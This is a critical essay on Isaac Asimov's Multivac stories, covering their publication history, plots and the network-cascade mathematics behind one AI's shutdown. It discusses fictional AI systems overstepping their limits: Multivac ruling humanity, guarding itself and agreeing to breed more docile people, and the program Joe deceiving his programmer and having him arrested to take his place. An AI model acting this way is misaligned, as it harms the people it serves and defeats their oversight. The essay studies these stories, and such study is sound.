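The experiment is flawed because Nemerson changes more than the one word. He speaks instead of Weaver, his manner is diffident, and he leaves out "pronto", so Multivac might have answered anyone who spoke to it less harshly. Asimov clearly means "please" to be the key item of the title, though, and the difference hardly affects the diagnosis, which is that Multivac minds being ordered about. This may also explain why it wouldn't tell the technicians what was wrong, since they had presumably asked rudely too.

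"Joyously" is the narrator's word, and it is the best evidence in the story that Multivac has feelings. Multivac is willing to calculate the price of wheat for ever if somebody speaks to it decently. It doesn't ask for rest, lighter work or any say in what people do with its answers, whereas in "All the Troubles of the World" it wanted to die. It still does some harm to get its way, bringing the world close to panic for three days. The *Saturday Evening Post* reprinted the story in 1972 as "The Computer That Went on Strike", according to Main. The title is apt, although Multivac doesn't announce its demand.

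In "Key Item", Multivac can frighten every city on Earth by not answering, so it has the power to withhold its work. But it gives no orders in that story or the three earlier ones, and in all four the outcome depends on how people handle it. Moore has to know what to look up, Henderson can ruin its data, a general can take away its problems, and Nemerson gets it running again by being polite.

Main dates the writing of "Key Item" to 1959, and the hardware in the story fits that early date. This Multivac runs on valves and relays, while the one in the 1961 war story already has solid-state components. If the date is right, Asimov thought of a Multivac that could be cheered up very soon after he thought of one that couldn't.

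Asimov Reviews dismisses "Key Item" as a poor man's version of "All the Troubles of the World", and likes "Point of View", from 1975, even less. "Key Item" is slighter than "All the Troubles of the World", a four-page joke with a one-word punchline. But Nemerson goes further than Othman, who only learned what Multivac wanted, by working out what would make it willing to go on. The story ends before Weaver can say whether he will be polite to it next time.

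## 1975: life under Multivac in "The Life and Times of Multivac"

In "The Life and Times of Multivac," most of humanity has died and robots do the work. Multivac governs the survivors and puts anyone who attacks it on trial. The story has no technicians. In "Key Item," Asimov's previous Multivac story, published six and a half years earlier, the computer sulked and still needed technicians to speak to it nicely.

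### A commission from the *Times*

By the autumn of 1974 The New York Times Magazine had turned down three of Asimov's articles in a row, and he had decided to refuse its next request. Asimov (1976), in *El hombre del Bicentenario*, the Spanish edition of his collection *The Bicentennial Man*, says that this was hard because the requests usually came from Gerald Walker, whom he liked enormously. Then Walker telephoned and asked for a forward-looking science fiction story of four thousand words about man and machine. Asimov started on 18 November and sent the story off without much hope. It appeared on 5 January 1975.

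"The Life and Times of Multivac" is often called the first fiction the *Times* ever commissioned. The claim comes from Asimov, who wrote more cautiously that, as far as he could find out, it was the first piece of fiction the paper had both commissioned and published. His wording allows for earlier stories that the paper printed but hadn't commissioned, and the claim depends on how thoroughly he checked. It is probably safe to repeat only with his "as far as I could find out" attached.

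Asimov had called the story "Mathematical Games", after the hobby of its main character, Ronald Bakst. He thought of restoring that title for the book, but he had come to like the rhythm of the new one, and a great many people knew the story by it. Although the magazine was on sale for only a day, more readers told him over the next two or three weeks that they had seen this story than had ever told him so about any other. He didn't want them to think he had changed the title to sell them the same story twice.

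Asimov's story of five million survivors first appeared in the same issue as a serious article on triage, the practice of deciding whom to save when not everyone can be saved. Some people suspected that the world would soon treat whole countries this way, and the article discussed which nations to give up on. William Levinson, the editor of *Physician's World*, saw the article and Asimov's name on the same contents page and asked him for a story about triage too.

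### "Man versus machine"

Asimov's introduction begins by defending science fiction as "the literature of change". He says it is the only kind of fiction that by definition takes place in a society very different from ours because of science and technology. Its writers thought about television, nuclear bombs and interplanetary exploration before most scientists and governments did. This has made the field respectable and has even brought it academic acceptance, an achievement he calls "somewhat dubious".

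Asimov then explains that many people were thinking about man versus machine, but anyone who argued about it in terms of the present would run into emotional hang-ups and side issues. So he moves the question several centuries ahead, past a catastrophe in which the remains of technology have saved the remains of mankind. With few people left and a hugely powerful machine, he thinks the problem becomes "stark and simple".

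It does become simpler, partly because Asimov has removed everybody who might control the machine. In the 1958 story, politicians and civil servants argued over what Multivac should do next. In 1975 it has no owner, government or staff, so nobody can use it against anybody else. Many people at the time were worried about that kind of misuse. Creative Computing, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, reprinted the story in its November and December 1975 issue, which was devoted to the effect of computers on society. The editorial, "The Computer Threat to Society", complains about supermarkets that replace price labels with bar codes and about a bank teller who used a computer to steal small sums from customers. It insists that the threat comes from what the computer makes possible, not from the computer itself. Most of the other articles are about privacy, fraud and record-keeping. Frank Cary,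 the chairman of IBM, wrote in to say that "in virtually every instance" people would use computers for good.

Asimov would have considered all of this a side issue. The catastrophe in his story also strengthens the case for Multivac, since the survivors owe it their lives. Anyone who wants to get rid of it has to explain why people would manage better this time.

### Five million people

Asimov never says what the "great catastrophes" were. Huge numbers of people died, and the computers saved the rest, directed the recovery and kept improving their own designs until they had all merged into Multivac. About four billion people lived on Earth when the story appeared, so roughly one in eight hundred would have been left. If they spread out evenly, each would have more than eleven square miles of land. People hardly ever see anyone outside their own circle unless they arrange to.

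The survivors live in comfort. Bakst presses a combination of buttons and gets lunch. He can fly wherever he likes or send a three-dimensional image of himself instead. People also live a long time. Bakst is in his nineties and has only begun to look old, his partner Noreen is past eighty, and Eldred, the senior member of the Congress, is 120.

Nobody has rebuilt the cities. In the text printed in Creative Computing Press' *Best of Creative Computing Vol 1* (1978), Denver is only a name for a stretch of wild Colorado, since most of the old city sites have been cleared. Bakst counts ten robots there and supposes they are looking after the ecology. Multivac keeps 50 million of these quiet, rarely seen robots at work around the world, ten for every human being.

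Multivac is no longer in any one place. Wires, optical fibres and microwaves connect its parts, and its brain consists of a hundred smaller brains that act as one. It has nearly a million outlets, about one for every five people, and a person can speak into one or near it. Multivac can talk to everybody at once, which would mean 50,000 conversations for each of the hundred brains, while still working on larger problems.

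| | "All the Troubles of the World" (1958) | "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975) |
|---|---|---|
| People | four billion | five million |
| Who does the work | people, in an economy Multivac directs | 50 million robots |
| Who decides what Multivac does | elected officials and civil servants | Multivac |
| How people consult it | a typed question at a station | speech, at any outlet |
| What it wants | to die | human happiness, as it understands it |

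### What Multivac allows

Under the main rule, people may take up any way of life they like unless Multivac judges it to be "subtractive to human happiness". Bakst has spent the past 23 years designing mathematical games, which please him and harm nobody.

The Congress is a self-appointed group of fourteen men and women who want people to run their own affairs. Bakst used to be a member. Multivac lets them say what they think of it because it considers talk unimportant. In the *Creative Computing* version, "It was only acts that Multivac prevented, diverted, or punished." This passage is missing from the Spanish edition of the book. It may be one of the few small changes and clarifications the *Times* had asked Asimov for. A computer that keeps track of everything must know about the Congress, and the passage explains why Multivac tolerates it.

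The characters don't behave as if talk were completely free, however. When Bakst tries to tell Noreen why his work matters, he stops because he doesn't know how to explain it safely. Later, while describing a plan to the Congress, he tells them that it is dangerous to talk as they are doing. People may complain about Multivac as much as they like, but discussing doing something about it means talking about an act.

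They can't rely on secrecy either. Bakst has a private interview with Multivac, and the Congress finds out what he asked for. He isn't surprised, saying they "had only to ask Multivac". In 1958 an official could still promise young people that nobody would read their files without good reason. The Multivac of 1975 apparently keeps no such promise, though it treats everyone alike. The Machines of "The Evitable Conflict" stayed in power by hiding what they were doing, but this Multivac tells its opponents what its supporters are doing.

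Bakst mentions two more offences in passing, "illegal parenthood" and taking up a life's work without permission. So people need a licence for the two things that probably matter most to them. Asimov doesn't explain the limit on parenthood, but unless he was careless with a round number, his figures suggest that Multivac has kept humanity at the size to which disaster reduced it. Five million people survived the catastrophes and five million are alive now. If the population had grown by only one per cent a year, it would have passed 36 million after two centuries. This Multivac gives people long lives and limits births, whereas the Galactic AC of "The Last Question" abolished death and left people to deal with the crowding.

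### The trial of Simon Hines

The story opens with the trial of Simon Hines, which the whole world can watch. Hines tried to smash a Multivac outlet while Bakst was standing there, but the outlet withstood the attack. Bakst thinks Hines was an incredible idiot, since Multivac could protect itself and losing one outlet in a million would not have mattered anyway.

Multivac is the judge. Creative Computing's text describes it as "so coldly objective and purely upright" that nobody needs to prosecute or defend, which leaves only the accused and the evidence. Bakst has to watch, and he has to testify when Multivac calls him at exactly the scheduled time. He reflects that human judges in the old days would have convicted Hines faster, less fairly and with a cruder punishment.

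He may be right, but Multivac is also the victim in this case and, since it already knew what Hines had done, the chief witness. Human courts have long held that nobody should judge his own case, however honest he is. Asimov's characters don't raise this objection, but Noreen and Bakst disagree about a related point. Noreen says Multivac would have suspended the sentence if there had been no human witness. Bakst replies that it might have done so for an unlicensed parent, but not for someone who had attacked Multivac. If Bakst is right, Multivac is stricter about offences against itself than about others, which is hard to reconcile with cold objectivity.

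Bakst is a biased source on this point. He tells Noreen that he had no choice, because keeping quiet would have made him an accessory and done Hines no good. But Asimov later reveals that Bakst testified to win Multivac's good will, as part of a plan to destroy it. He needed Noreen to be wrong about the suspended sentence, and the story doesn't make clear whether she was.

The sentence takes away all of Hines's work permits for two years. This is harsher than it sounds, because in a world where nobody has to work, a permit gives a person something to do with his time. Hines does keep his home, his food and presumably his robots, and two years is a small part of a life that may last 120.

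The Congress has its own court, and its penalty is harsher. For fifteen days after the trial nobody visits or calls Bakst. Then Noreen tells him that the Congress will try him and will drop him. Multivac will protect him from physical harm, but it won't make people see him or speak to him, and she warns him that without human company he won't be able to think. Multivac doesn't interfere in this one part of life, and its opponents use it to threaten a man with losing his mind. Bakst looks forward to a human trial because it will be free of Multivac's "tyranny of absolute justice", but the Congress has decided the verdict before hearing his defence.

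### Noreen and Bakst

Noreen and Bakst had been together for five happy years, and their quarrel is the story's main argument about Multivac. She refuses to say she has come back to him, though after some hesitation she eats the lunch he orders for her.

Bakst asks her to remember the twentieth century, and whether she would go back to it now that people live long, secure and happy lives. She wouldn't. She dismisses his history as "demon tales to frighten us" and says that people have learned their lesson. She says Multivac's help brought them through, but they no longer need it, and more of it "will soften us to death". She wants people to run the farms, mines and factories themselves.

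Noreen wants to keep the robots, though, to do the heavy work under human orders. She and Bakst therefore disagree about who should be in charge of the machines, and their disagreement depends on where the safety of the past few centuries came from. People could keep that safety without Multivac if it came from the robots and from what people learned, but not if it came from Multivac's judgement. Neither offers any evidence. Noreen can point to one change in people, and she shows it herself when she is angry enough to hit Bakst but doesn't because, Asimov writes, the habit of nonviolence was too ingrained. But people acquired that habit while Multivac was protecting them, and nobody knows how long it would last without the computer.

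When Bakst asks how well people would run things, Noreen says well enough, and better with practice. Bakst, a gifted mathematician, looks at robots working a short distance away and has no idea what they are doing. If someone that clever knows so little about what keeps him alive, people have certainly gone soft, which supports her case. But they would also be bad at taking over at first, and with only five million of them left they would have little room for mistakes while they practised. Noreen answers that people need the stimulation even if they run things badly, because without it they will all die.

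She also objects that life under Multivac is worthless, which, if true, would be true even if people lived to 120 in perfect health. When Bakst says that they can choose their own work, she replies that they can do so only "as long as it's unimportant". Multivac already does anything that people need done, and it must approve any work that affects other people's happiness, so what is left is mostly harmless, like a hobby. She doesn't accuse it of forbidding important work out of spite. She mocks Bakst's games, saying that they will find a way from the womb to the grave with a minimum of risks and that everybody will thank Multivac along the way.

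Bakst could have answered that people have always enjoyed pastimes that nobody needed. Noreen half admits that unimportant work has value, since she is angry that Hines has lost his. Instead, Bakst says that his own work can be important, but he can't tell her how, because he means to use his mathematics against Multivac. The best case for the computer therefore comes from a man who is secretly on Noreen's side. That doesn't weaken the case, but it leaves Multivac as the only one in the story who both argues for Multivac and believes in it.

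Eldred sums up the disagreement when she tells Bakst, "What you call security, the rest of us call slavery." Her side may be smaller than "the rest of us" suggests, because the Congress has fourteen members and nobody elected them. But Multivac says that "so many" human beings fail to accept its decisions, so the discontent has spread well beyond the Congress. The story doesn't show the other five million people, so readers can't tell how many would give up a long and comfortable life to run a mine.

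In "The Evitable Conflict", Calvin tells Byerley that humanity never had any say in its own future. Noreen doesn't claim otherwise, but she has a reply that Byerley never thought of. She thinks people have to start having a say now because of what happens to them if they don't.

### A computer that knows its own worth

Multivac speaks in whatever language the listener understands best, in a beautiful voice that isn't quite male or female. Its machinery always makes a "whispering chuckle" under the voice. It answers questions at any time, but it grants an interview only as a favour, when it decides that one is necessary.

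The Multivac of 1975 has grown "chary" of its time, although Asimov says that the problems of the whole world don't use up its capacity. He suggests that this may come from its continual self-improvement, which is making it more aware of its own worth and less patient with trivial matters. His earlier computers were more patient. The 1958 Multivac would answer students who asked silly questions to catch it out, and the computers of "The Last Question" improved themselves for ten trillion years without getting tired of one question.

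Bakst finds this out when he asks it to help with a mathematical problem about genes. Multivac objects that the work would take a great deal of its time and asks, in Creative Computing's text, "How could I justify this to myself?" No official could order it to take on the problem, and it mentions no one else it might have to answer to. It could also never finish the problem. There is an odd clicking, and Bakst shivers at the thought that Multivac might be trying not to laugh. This is only his guess, but he isn't ready to accept something so human in it.

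Multivac still means well. Its makers designed it to work for the good of the human species, and it says its own designs have kept to that purpose. It can't understand why so many people fail to see this, and it tells Bakst, "I have not yet completed the analysis of that phenomenon." Noreen could easily explain it, and Multivac must have heard her objection many times, since it keeps track of everything. But it has decided that talk is unimportant, so it treats people's reasons for objecting as a fact about them that it has yet to explain, and doesn't seem to consider that they might be right.

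Multivac changes its voice for the interview. Bakst has gone to a substation because he thinks that will bring him closer to it, and for a moment he expects it to appear in human form, "the brain made flesh". The phrase adapts the Gospel of John, in which the Word was made flesh. Multivac doesn't appear, but it speaks in "a still, small voice, beautiful and insinuating, almost in his ear". The "still, small voice" comes from the First Book of Kings. The prophet Elijah, hiding on a mountain, sees a great wind, an earthquake and a fire, and God is in none of them. Then he hears a still small voice, which asks him what he is doing there.

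Asimov had already given a computer God's words at the end of "The Last Question", where they create a universe. Here the effect is more uncomfortable, because "insinuating" suggests a flatterer or a tempter. Elijah tells God that the people have forsaken him and that he alone is left. Bakst makes a similar claim when Multivac greets him by remarking that his fellow human beings disapprove of him. He replies that this doesn't matter, because he accepts Multivac's decisions. He is pretending to be the one faithful man among people who have turned away.

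## 1975: how Bakst shuts Multivac down, and whether his mathematics holds

Bakst is only pretending to have faith in Multivac. More than ten years earlier, he had found a way to shut it down by treating its design as one of his mathematical games. In Creative Computing's text, he knows how its links run from continent to continent, and he asks himself how to arrange such a network so that the flow of information never jams, and how to prove that every arrangement has at least one point "which, on disconnection . . . ?" Asimov breaks off the question there, and readers don't learn what disconnection would do until Bakst is standing near the point. Bakst left the Congress once he understood the game, because its members could only talk.

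Multivac also knew about the point and protected it with electronic defences and robots. Bakst needed Multivac to trust him enough to let him come close, and to be too busy to wonder why he had come. He tried to earn its trust by leaving the Congress, by everything he did afterwards and finally by testifying against Hines. But Hines's attack forced him to hurry, because Multivac might double its guard in response, so he asked for his interview before he was ready.

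Oddly, Multivac keeps track of everything but doesn't suspect a man who spends his days on networks modelled on it. Perhaps it ignores both his games and the Congress because it punishes acts, and a proof doesn't count as an act until somebody uses it.

### The bait

When Multivac asks how it could justify giving his problem so much time, Bakst deliberately keeps his pitch simple. He says that the right combination of genes might produce people who are more content to leave decisions to Multivac, more willing to believe that it means to make them happy, and more eager to be happy. Multivac replies, "I see what you mean. It is . . . good." It agrees to devote some time to the problem.

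The offer works because Multivac has just admitted that it can't explain why so many people reject its decisions. If the decisions are right, the fault must lie in the people, and Bakst is offering a way to correct it. The new people would have the same food, work permits and robots as people have now, but they would not mind. If happiness means contentment, as Multivac seems to think, hardly any other project could do so much good.

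Multivac's reply may be another allusion to scripture. In Genesis, God sees that what he has made is good, and Multivac says the same about a kind of human being that nobody has made yet.

### Six billion genes

Before it agreed, Multivac objected that the job was too big. In Creative Computing's reprint, it says that a human cell has six billion different genes, each with perhaps fifty variations in existence. Even working at its fastest speed for the longest possible lifetime of the universe, it says, it could list only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Choosing one variation for each gene gives 50 to the power of six billion combinations, which is about a 1 followed by 10.2 billion zeros.

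Geneticists now count about 20,000 human genes that code for proteins, so Multivac's figure of six billion is about 300,000 times too high. Six billion is roughly the number of DNA "letters" in a human cell, three billion from each parent. Asimov, who had taught biochemistry, may have had that number in mind.

Multivac's conclusion is right despite its mistaken genetics. Even with the correct figure of 20,000 genes, there are about 10^34,000 combinations, too many to list. A computer that listed 10^30 of them every second for 10^100 years would get through about 3 × 10^137, enough to cover eighty genes but not eighty-one.

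Bakst answers that nobody needs a complete list, because some combinations are more probable than others. By "building probability upon probability" he hopes to cut the task enormously, but he doesn't say how. A simple method would be to test genes in small groups and build on the results. If every gene acted by itself, trying each variation once would be enough. But genes affect one another, so a careful searcher would go on to test pairs, then groups of three, and so on.

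| Genes tested together | Combinations, with 20,000 genes | Combinations, with Multivac's six billion |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1 million | 300 billion |
| two | 500 billion | 4.5 × 10^22 |
| three | 1.7 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^33 |
| all | about 10^34,000 | about 10^10,200,000,000 |

The problem makes good bait because each stage is a finite job that should give a better answer than the one before, but the next stage is always vastly larger. Multivac can therefore keep making progress without ever finishing. It also has no guarantee that obedience to a computer depends on genes. Noreen's nonviolence, for example, is a habit. Multivac takes up the problem even though Bakst says only that the right combination "might" work.

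### Two months of small faults

Over the next two months, machines that had always worked begin to fail briefly in small ways. Bakst greets each fault with "somber pleasure". When he returns a call from Noreen, the connection breaks three times before it holds. He is in Denver, and she tells him the Congress will try him there and then. The images of all fourteen members, six men and eight women, appear in front of him.

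They accuse him of betraying all men by asking for a strain of humanity that would accept slavery without question. Bakst admits that he suggested breeding "a more contented humanity" and asks whether that is a betrayal. Eldred expects him to argue that nobody can withstand Multivac and that people have gained security, but he says that isn't his defence. He says Multivac would not have accepted the problem on any other terms and has now put all its spare circuits to work on it. It runs the world with a "skimpy minimum" of effort, because its sense of ethics lets nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and it believes that nothing could make people happier than accepting Multivac.

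The Congress has only Bakst's word for what Multivac is thinking. But all the members seem to have noticed the faults, since nobody contradicts him when he asks, and no robot has come to stop him, though he has been talking openly about destroying Multivac.

Noreen sees the weakness in the plan at once. Multivac will eventually either solve the problem or decide that it is insoluble. Either way the distraction will end, and if Multivac solves the problem, slavery will be permanent. Bakst doesn't really answer her. He says that Multivac is distracted *for now*, and hurries on. He has risked the freedom of everyone not yet born without asking anyone's permission.

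Bakst bets that Multivac, which wants people to be happy, won't settle for making them only fairly happy. He expects the value of the goal to lure it on to "greater and greater complications", and its conscientiousness does bring it down. A less conscientious computer might have stopped at the first combination that made people somewhat more docile, and the plan would have backfired.

Multivac also makes a mistake by its own standards. It presumably guards Denver for the reason Calvin gave in "The Evitable Conflict", that humanity can't do without the computer that looks after it. However much good the new people would do, Multivac should have kept enough circuits on guard, since it had to survive to breed them.

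### Does every network have a fatal point?

Bakst tells the Congress he has a proof that any network, however complicated and redundant, must have at least one place into which all the currents can funnel "under particular circumstances". If somebody interferes with that place, other parts overload and break down, which overloads still others, until nothing works. He calls this "the fatal apoplectic stroke". Asimov doesn't give the proof, and the claim is not true of every network.

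Some networks have no vital point. If one computer in a ring stops, the rest still form a chain, and each can still reach all the others. An articulation point is a point whose loss does split a network. Tian, Bashan and colleagues (2016), in *Articulation Points in Complex Networks*, counted them in a wide range of real networks. In the power grids of two American regions, about 24 per cent of the nodes were articulation points, almost the highest share they found. But 22 of the 28 food webs they examined had none, so the extinction of any one species would not have disconnected the web. They also calculated that a random network loses all its articulation points once it has enough links. Redundancy can therefore remove this weakness, contrary to what Bakst says.

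Engineers had this idea before Asimov wrote the story. Baran's RAND Corporation memorandum *On Distributed Communications* (1964) showed how much better distributed networks survive an enemy attack on their stations and links than centralized ones do. Multivac, with its hundred linked brains, sounds like a distributed network.

A ring can still fail from overload, however, and overload is what Bakst describes. Suppose that *n* identical computers carry a load of 1 each, and that when one stops, the others share its load equally. Each survivor then carries:

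*n* / (*n* − 1)

The network survives if every computer can carry its share of the lost computer's load on top of its own. Suppose each can carry 1.2 times its normal load. In a network of four, the loss of one leaves the other three carrying 1.33 times their normal load, and they all fail. In a network of ten, the remaining nine carry 1.11 times their normal load and keep running. The bigger the network, the less a single loss matters. If Multivac's hundred brains were equal, they would need only about one per cent of spare capacity to survive the loss of any one of them. With 20 per cent to spare, they could lose sixteen at once.

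*Optimizing the robustness of electrical power systems against cascading failures* (2016) traces this rule of equal sharing to a model of parallel fibres that share one pulling force, like the strands of a rope. More generally, if each part has a fraction α of spare capacity, the network can survive losing up to α/(1 + α) of its parts at once. *Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model* (2015) gives the same fraction as the largest loss that a power system of this kind can survive. Close to the limit, a slightly larger failure can have a much larger effect.

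Bakst's mathematics holds up better for real networks, because their loads are uneven. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, simulated networks in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity exceeds that load by a fixed percentage. In very uneven networks of about 5,000 nodes with a 20 per cent margin, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others. When every node had exactly three links, a 5 per cent margin was enough to prevent a cascade. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load.

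The effect of a line failure depends on the grid's conditions as well as its layout. In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines, in 46 snapshots from different seasons and levels of demand. They simulated the failure of three lines at a time. On average, well under one per cent of the lines in a snapshot were vulnerable to overload. The same disturbance could do nothing under some conditions and cause a large cascade under others, and in one run three failures led to 254.

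So Bakst is wrong to say "always," but his phrase "under particular circumstances" is apt, perhaps more so than he deserves credit for. Many large networks have a few places where the right damage at the right moment can disable much of the network. Multivac seems to be one of these networks. It continually redesigns itself, so if it could have removed the weak point by adding links, it would hardly have needed to post guards there.

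### What the spare circuits were for

Bakst says that he gave Multivac the gene problem to distract it. In the equal-sharing model, the problem would also have made his false theorem true for Multivac, though he never mentions this. If Multivac has put every spare circuit to work, each part is carrying as much as it can, and its capacity is exactly 1. Losing any one part raises the load on each of the others to *n*/(*n* − 1), which is always more than 1, so the network collapses whether it has four parts or a million.

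An obvious objection is that Multivac could have dropped the genes and used those circuits to take up the load. *Capacity-Aware Redistribution Control for Mitigation of Cascading Failures in Networks* (Pratap and Hans, 2026) gives the condition for such a rescue. When several nodes fail together, the survivors can absorb all their load only if no group of failed nodes has more load than its surviving neighbours have room for. Otherwise a controller has to give up some of the load to save the rest. In the paper's simulations, a controller using this method prevented further failures in every case, though on very uneven networks it sometimes had to leave more load unserved.

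Multivac was carrying an enormous load of work that nobody urgently needed. Dropping the genetic problem might have saved it, but some part of Multivac would have had to notice the overload and decide in time, and Bakst's whole purpose was to prevent that.

Multivac might also have survived in part. *Overload-Based Cascades in Multiplex Flow Networks with Partial Functionality* (İrsoy and Yağan, 2026) models cascading failures, like those in power grids, supply chains and cloud computing centres, in which a node can fail at one job and keep doing another. In this model, a network can lose one service and keep the rest, and it can be more robust than one whose nodes must do everything or nothing. Multivac could likewise have lost its genetics work and kept talking to people, but Asimov has it stop all at once.

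### The silence at Denver

As he talks, Bakst walks in "a calm saunter" towards the place where Multivac's lines converge, and the fourteen images move along with him. He uncouples a joint with "a sharp yank" and holds his breath. He has calculated where the point should be but has never been able to test it, and he wishes he'd had more time to make certain. In the 1958 story, Multivac sent a boy to pull a lever without telling him what it did. Here Bakst knows what the joint does and Multivac doesn't.

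The whispering sound stops for good. The robots in the distance go on working, and none comes for Bakst. He announces that Multivac has burned out and that nobody can rebuild it. He doesn't say why not, but Multivac designed itself, so presumably nobody else knows how. In Creative Computing's text he feels "almost drunk" at his own words. He tells the Congress, "I have given us our freedom," and the fourteen images stare at him. He says sharply that they have talked of freedom and now they have it. The story ends with him asking "uncertainly", "Isn't that what you want?"

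By the Congress's own account, the answer should be yes. Bakst has given them what they asked for without killing anyone, and the robots that Noreen wanted to keep are still working. Asimov could have ended the story at the word "freedom" if he had wanted readers simply to cheer. Instead he adds a few more lines, in which Bakst, the only person who speaks, loses his confidence.

The silence of the Congress suggests shock, since Asimov describes its members as "stupefied." A few minutes earlier they were condemning Bakst for making Multivac's rule permanent, and they have had less than a minute to take in that it is over. Some of the silence could also be regret. They had been able to denounce Multivac safely for years, and they may never have expected to get what they demanded, or may have liked demanding it better. But Bakst is more likely to feel regret at this point, because he has given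 up Noreen and all his friends to shut Multivac down and is starting to wonder whether the members wanted it.

Fear of the work ahead is a better explanation for the silence, because it relies on what Noreen said rather than on a guess about fourteen faces. She promised that people would get better at running things with practice, and they have to start that evening. Five million people, many of them very old, must take charge of the robots, and even Bakst doesn't know what the ones in front of him are doing. The robots are still following instructions from a computer that no longer exists, and Asimov doesn't say how long they will go on or whether they will take orders from anyone else. People also can't be sure of getting lunch by pressing a few buttons. They can be glad to be free and still be frightened, so the silence needn't mean that the Congress was wrong to want freedom.

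It is also puzzling that the three-dimensional images of fourteen Congress members remain after Multivac dies, since calls had kept failing when it was only distracted. If the images have frozen, the silence only means that the connection has failed, and Bakst has cut himself off from all human company, as the Congress had threatened to do to him. Asimov probably didn't mean this, since he describes the weight of the silence and not a fault in the equipment. But it remains unclear how the members would have answered without Multivac, or how anyone will tell the rest of the five million.

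Bakst asks the Congress what it wants only after he has shut Multivac down, when the answer can no longer change anything. He objected to a computer deciding what was good for people, but he then made that decision for them himself, without a vote and without warning even the people on his own side. The Congress does not answer him, whereas Multivac answers plainly when Othman asks what it wants in "All the Troubles of the World".

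## 1975 to 1992: the last Multivac stories and what Asimov said about rule by computer

In July 1975, six months after the story in which Bakst shuts Multivac down, Asimov published "Point of View," in which people hope to cure Multivac by letting it rest. The story appeared in *Boys' Life*, the magazine of the American Boy Scouts, and its hero is thirteen. Three more Multivac stories followed by 1983. In those years editors and broadcasters also kept asking Asimov what computers would do to the world, and his answers are an incomplete record of his views outside his fiction.

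### Two hours off

Roger goes looking for his father, Atkins, on a Sunday. The staff of this Multivac live on the grounds with their families, and Atkins has spent nine hours searching for a fault. Roger can hear Multivac chuckle and whir, but some of its answers are wrong.

Roger asks how anybody can tell that an answer is wrong if only Multivac knows the answers. Atkins says that the staff sometimes find an answer odd and ask the question again. If the second answer is different, one of the two must be wrong. But he knows that nobody repeats a question when the wrong answer looks plausible, and people may act on it and meet disaster five years later.

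Atkins thinks the builders gave Multivac "the wrong smartness". If it were as clever as a man, it could tell them what was wrong, and if it were as stupid as an ordinary machine, it would break down in simple ways. Instead, it is clever enough to go wrong in complicated ways but too stupid to explain them. The staff can't make it cleverer and don't dare make it stupider. They also can't shut it down to search for the fault properly, because the world's problems keep piling up.

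Atkins compares Multivac to an idiot, and Roger suggests it may be more like a kid, who would get tired and feel rotten after doing homework for hours and would make mistakes, "maybe even on purpose". Roger proposes giving Multivac an hour or two a day to whir by itself any way it wants. Atkins tries this on his pocket computer and decides that 22 hours he can be sure of are better than 24 that might be all wrong.

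Resting Multivac for two hours a day could reduce the number of right answers Atkins gets. If Multivac is right 95 per cent of the time, a full day's work contains 22.8 hours' worth of right answers, which is more than 22 perfect hours could. But Atkins can't tell which answers are wrong, and any of them might be disastrous, so resting it is still worthwhile if it works.

The remedy resembles the one in "Key Item", where Nemerson says "please". In both stories the technicians look for a broken part, and somebody else asks how a person would feel in Multivac's place. Roger's plan goes further than politeness, because it would set aside a twelfth of the computer's time for Multivac itself. Othman never thought of this treatment in the 1958 story. Nemerson's idea is also proved right immediately, whereas "Point of View" ends before anyone tries the rest cure, with Atkins asking his son whether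 he is sure and Roger answering that a kid has to play too.

Atkins might have thought of it himself. At the start his boss orders him to take a break, eat something and have a nap, because after nine hours he is no longer doing any good, but nobody in the room applies the same reasoning to Multivac.

### A program that takes its programmer's place

"True Love" appeared in February 1977 in *American Way*, American Airlines' magazine, which had asked for a Valentine's Day story. Asimov recalled in his autobiography that he wrote it to console himself after his daughter went home from a Thanksgiving visit.

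The narrator is Joe, a program that runs as part of the "Multivac-complex" and can reach the records of everyone on Earth. His programmer, Milton Davidson, is nearly forty and has never found the right woman, so he tells Joe to find her. Joe first eliminates all 3,784,982,874 men. Milton then rules out women by age, height, IQ, children, genetic traits and red hair, and after two weeks 235 remain, about one woman in sixteen million. Eight of them look like the beauty queens whose pictures Milton brings in. Joe arranges jobs for them near Milton, one at a time, but Milton feels nothing for any of them.

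Joe asks whether Milton pleases them. Milton sees that love has to go both ways and decides that Joe must know him thoroughly to find him a match. For weeks he tells Joe about his parents, his schooling and the girls he admired from a distance, and he adjusts the program to think as he does. Joe also arranges for the other 227 women to have psychiatric examinations so he can compare their minds with Milton's. Joe's sentences grow longer and begin to sound like Milton's. He settles on Charity Jones, who works at the Library of History in Wichita, and has her transferred.

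Then the police arrest Milton for an offence he committed ten years earlier. Milton had told Joe about it, and Joe passed it on. Milton can't expose Joe without making his own crime worse. Charity will arrive on Valentine's Day, and Joe plans to tell her that she is his true love.

Joe gets this wish from Milton, along with the vocabulary. The 1958 Multivac wanted to die after taking in the private troubles of four billion people. Joe takes in the troubles of one lonely man, Milton, and wants what Milton wants. He may not think that he has broken his instructions. Milton had allowed him to move people about illegally, but not "for anyone but him", and had also said that talking to Joe was almost like talking to another self. Joe reports that Charity's data fit "ours", and a few lines later that the match "fit me".

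Joe's plot is better than the one in "All the Troubles of the World" because he leaves no records for officials to read. Milton has told him to keep all additions to the file to himself. His one oversight is Charity, whom he matched to a man's personality without asking whether she wanted to be loved by a program, though he himself had pointed out that the women's feelings mattered.

Asimov says he included these two computer stories in *The Complete Robot* because he thought both computers had enough intelligence and personality to be "indistinguishable from a robot". If so, the First Law ought to bind Joe, who has his own programmer locked up, but Asimov doesn't comment on that. He admits that "Sally", an earlier story in the same book, seems to have no Three Laws and has more than a hint of the robot as a menace, and adds that he can do that once in a while if he wants to.

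### An alien ship and a gardener

The last two stories are slight. Asimov wrote "It Is Coming" in 1979 for Field Enterprises, which syndicated it to newspapers, according to the *It Is Coming* entry in An SF and Fantasy Bibliography. Some lists instead give an advertising brochure as its first publication. The story ran in four parts, each with a summary of the story so far.

In one story, an alien ship approaches Earth and people turn to Multivac for help. Fantasy Literature's *The Winds of Change… and Other Stories by Isaac Asimov* calls the story fairly suspenseful and its ending ominous. The visitors' message turns out to be meant for an unexpected recipient, probably Multivac rather than the people who asked it for help.

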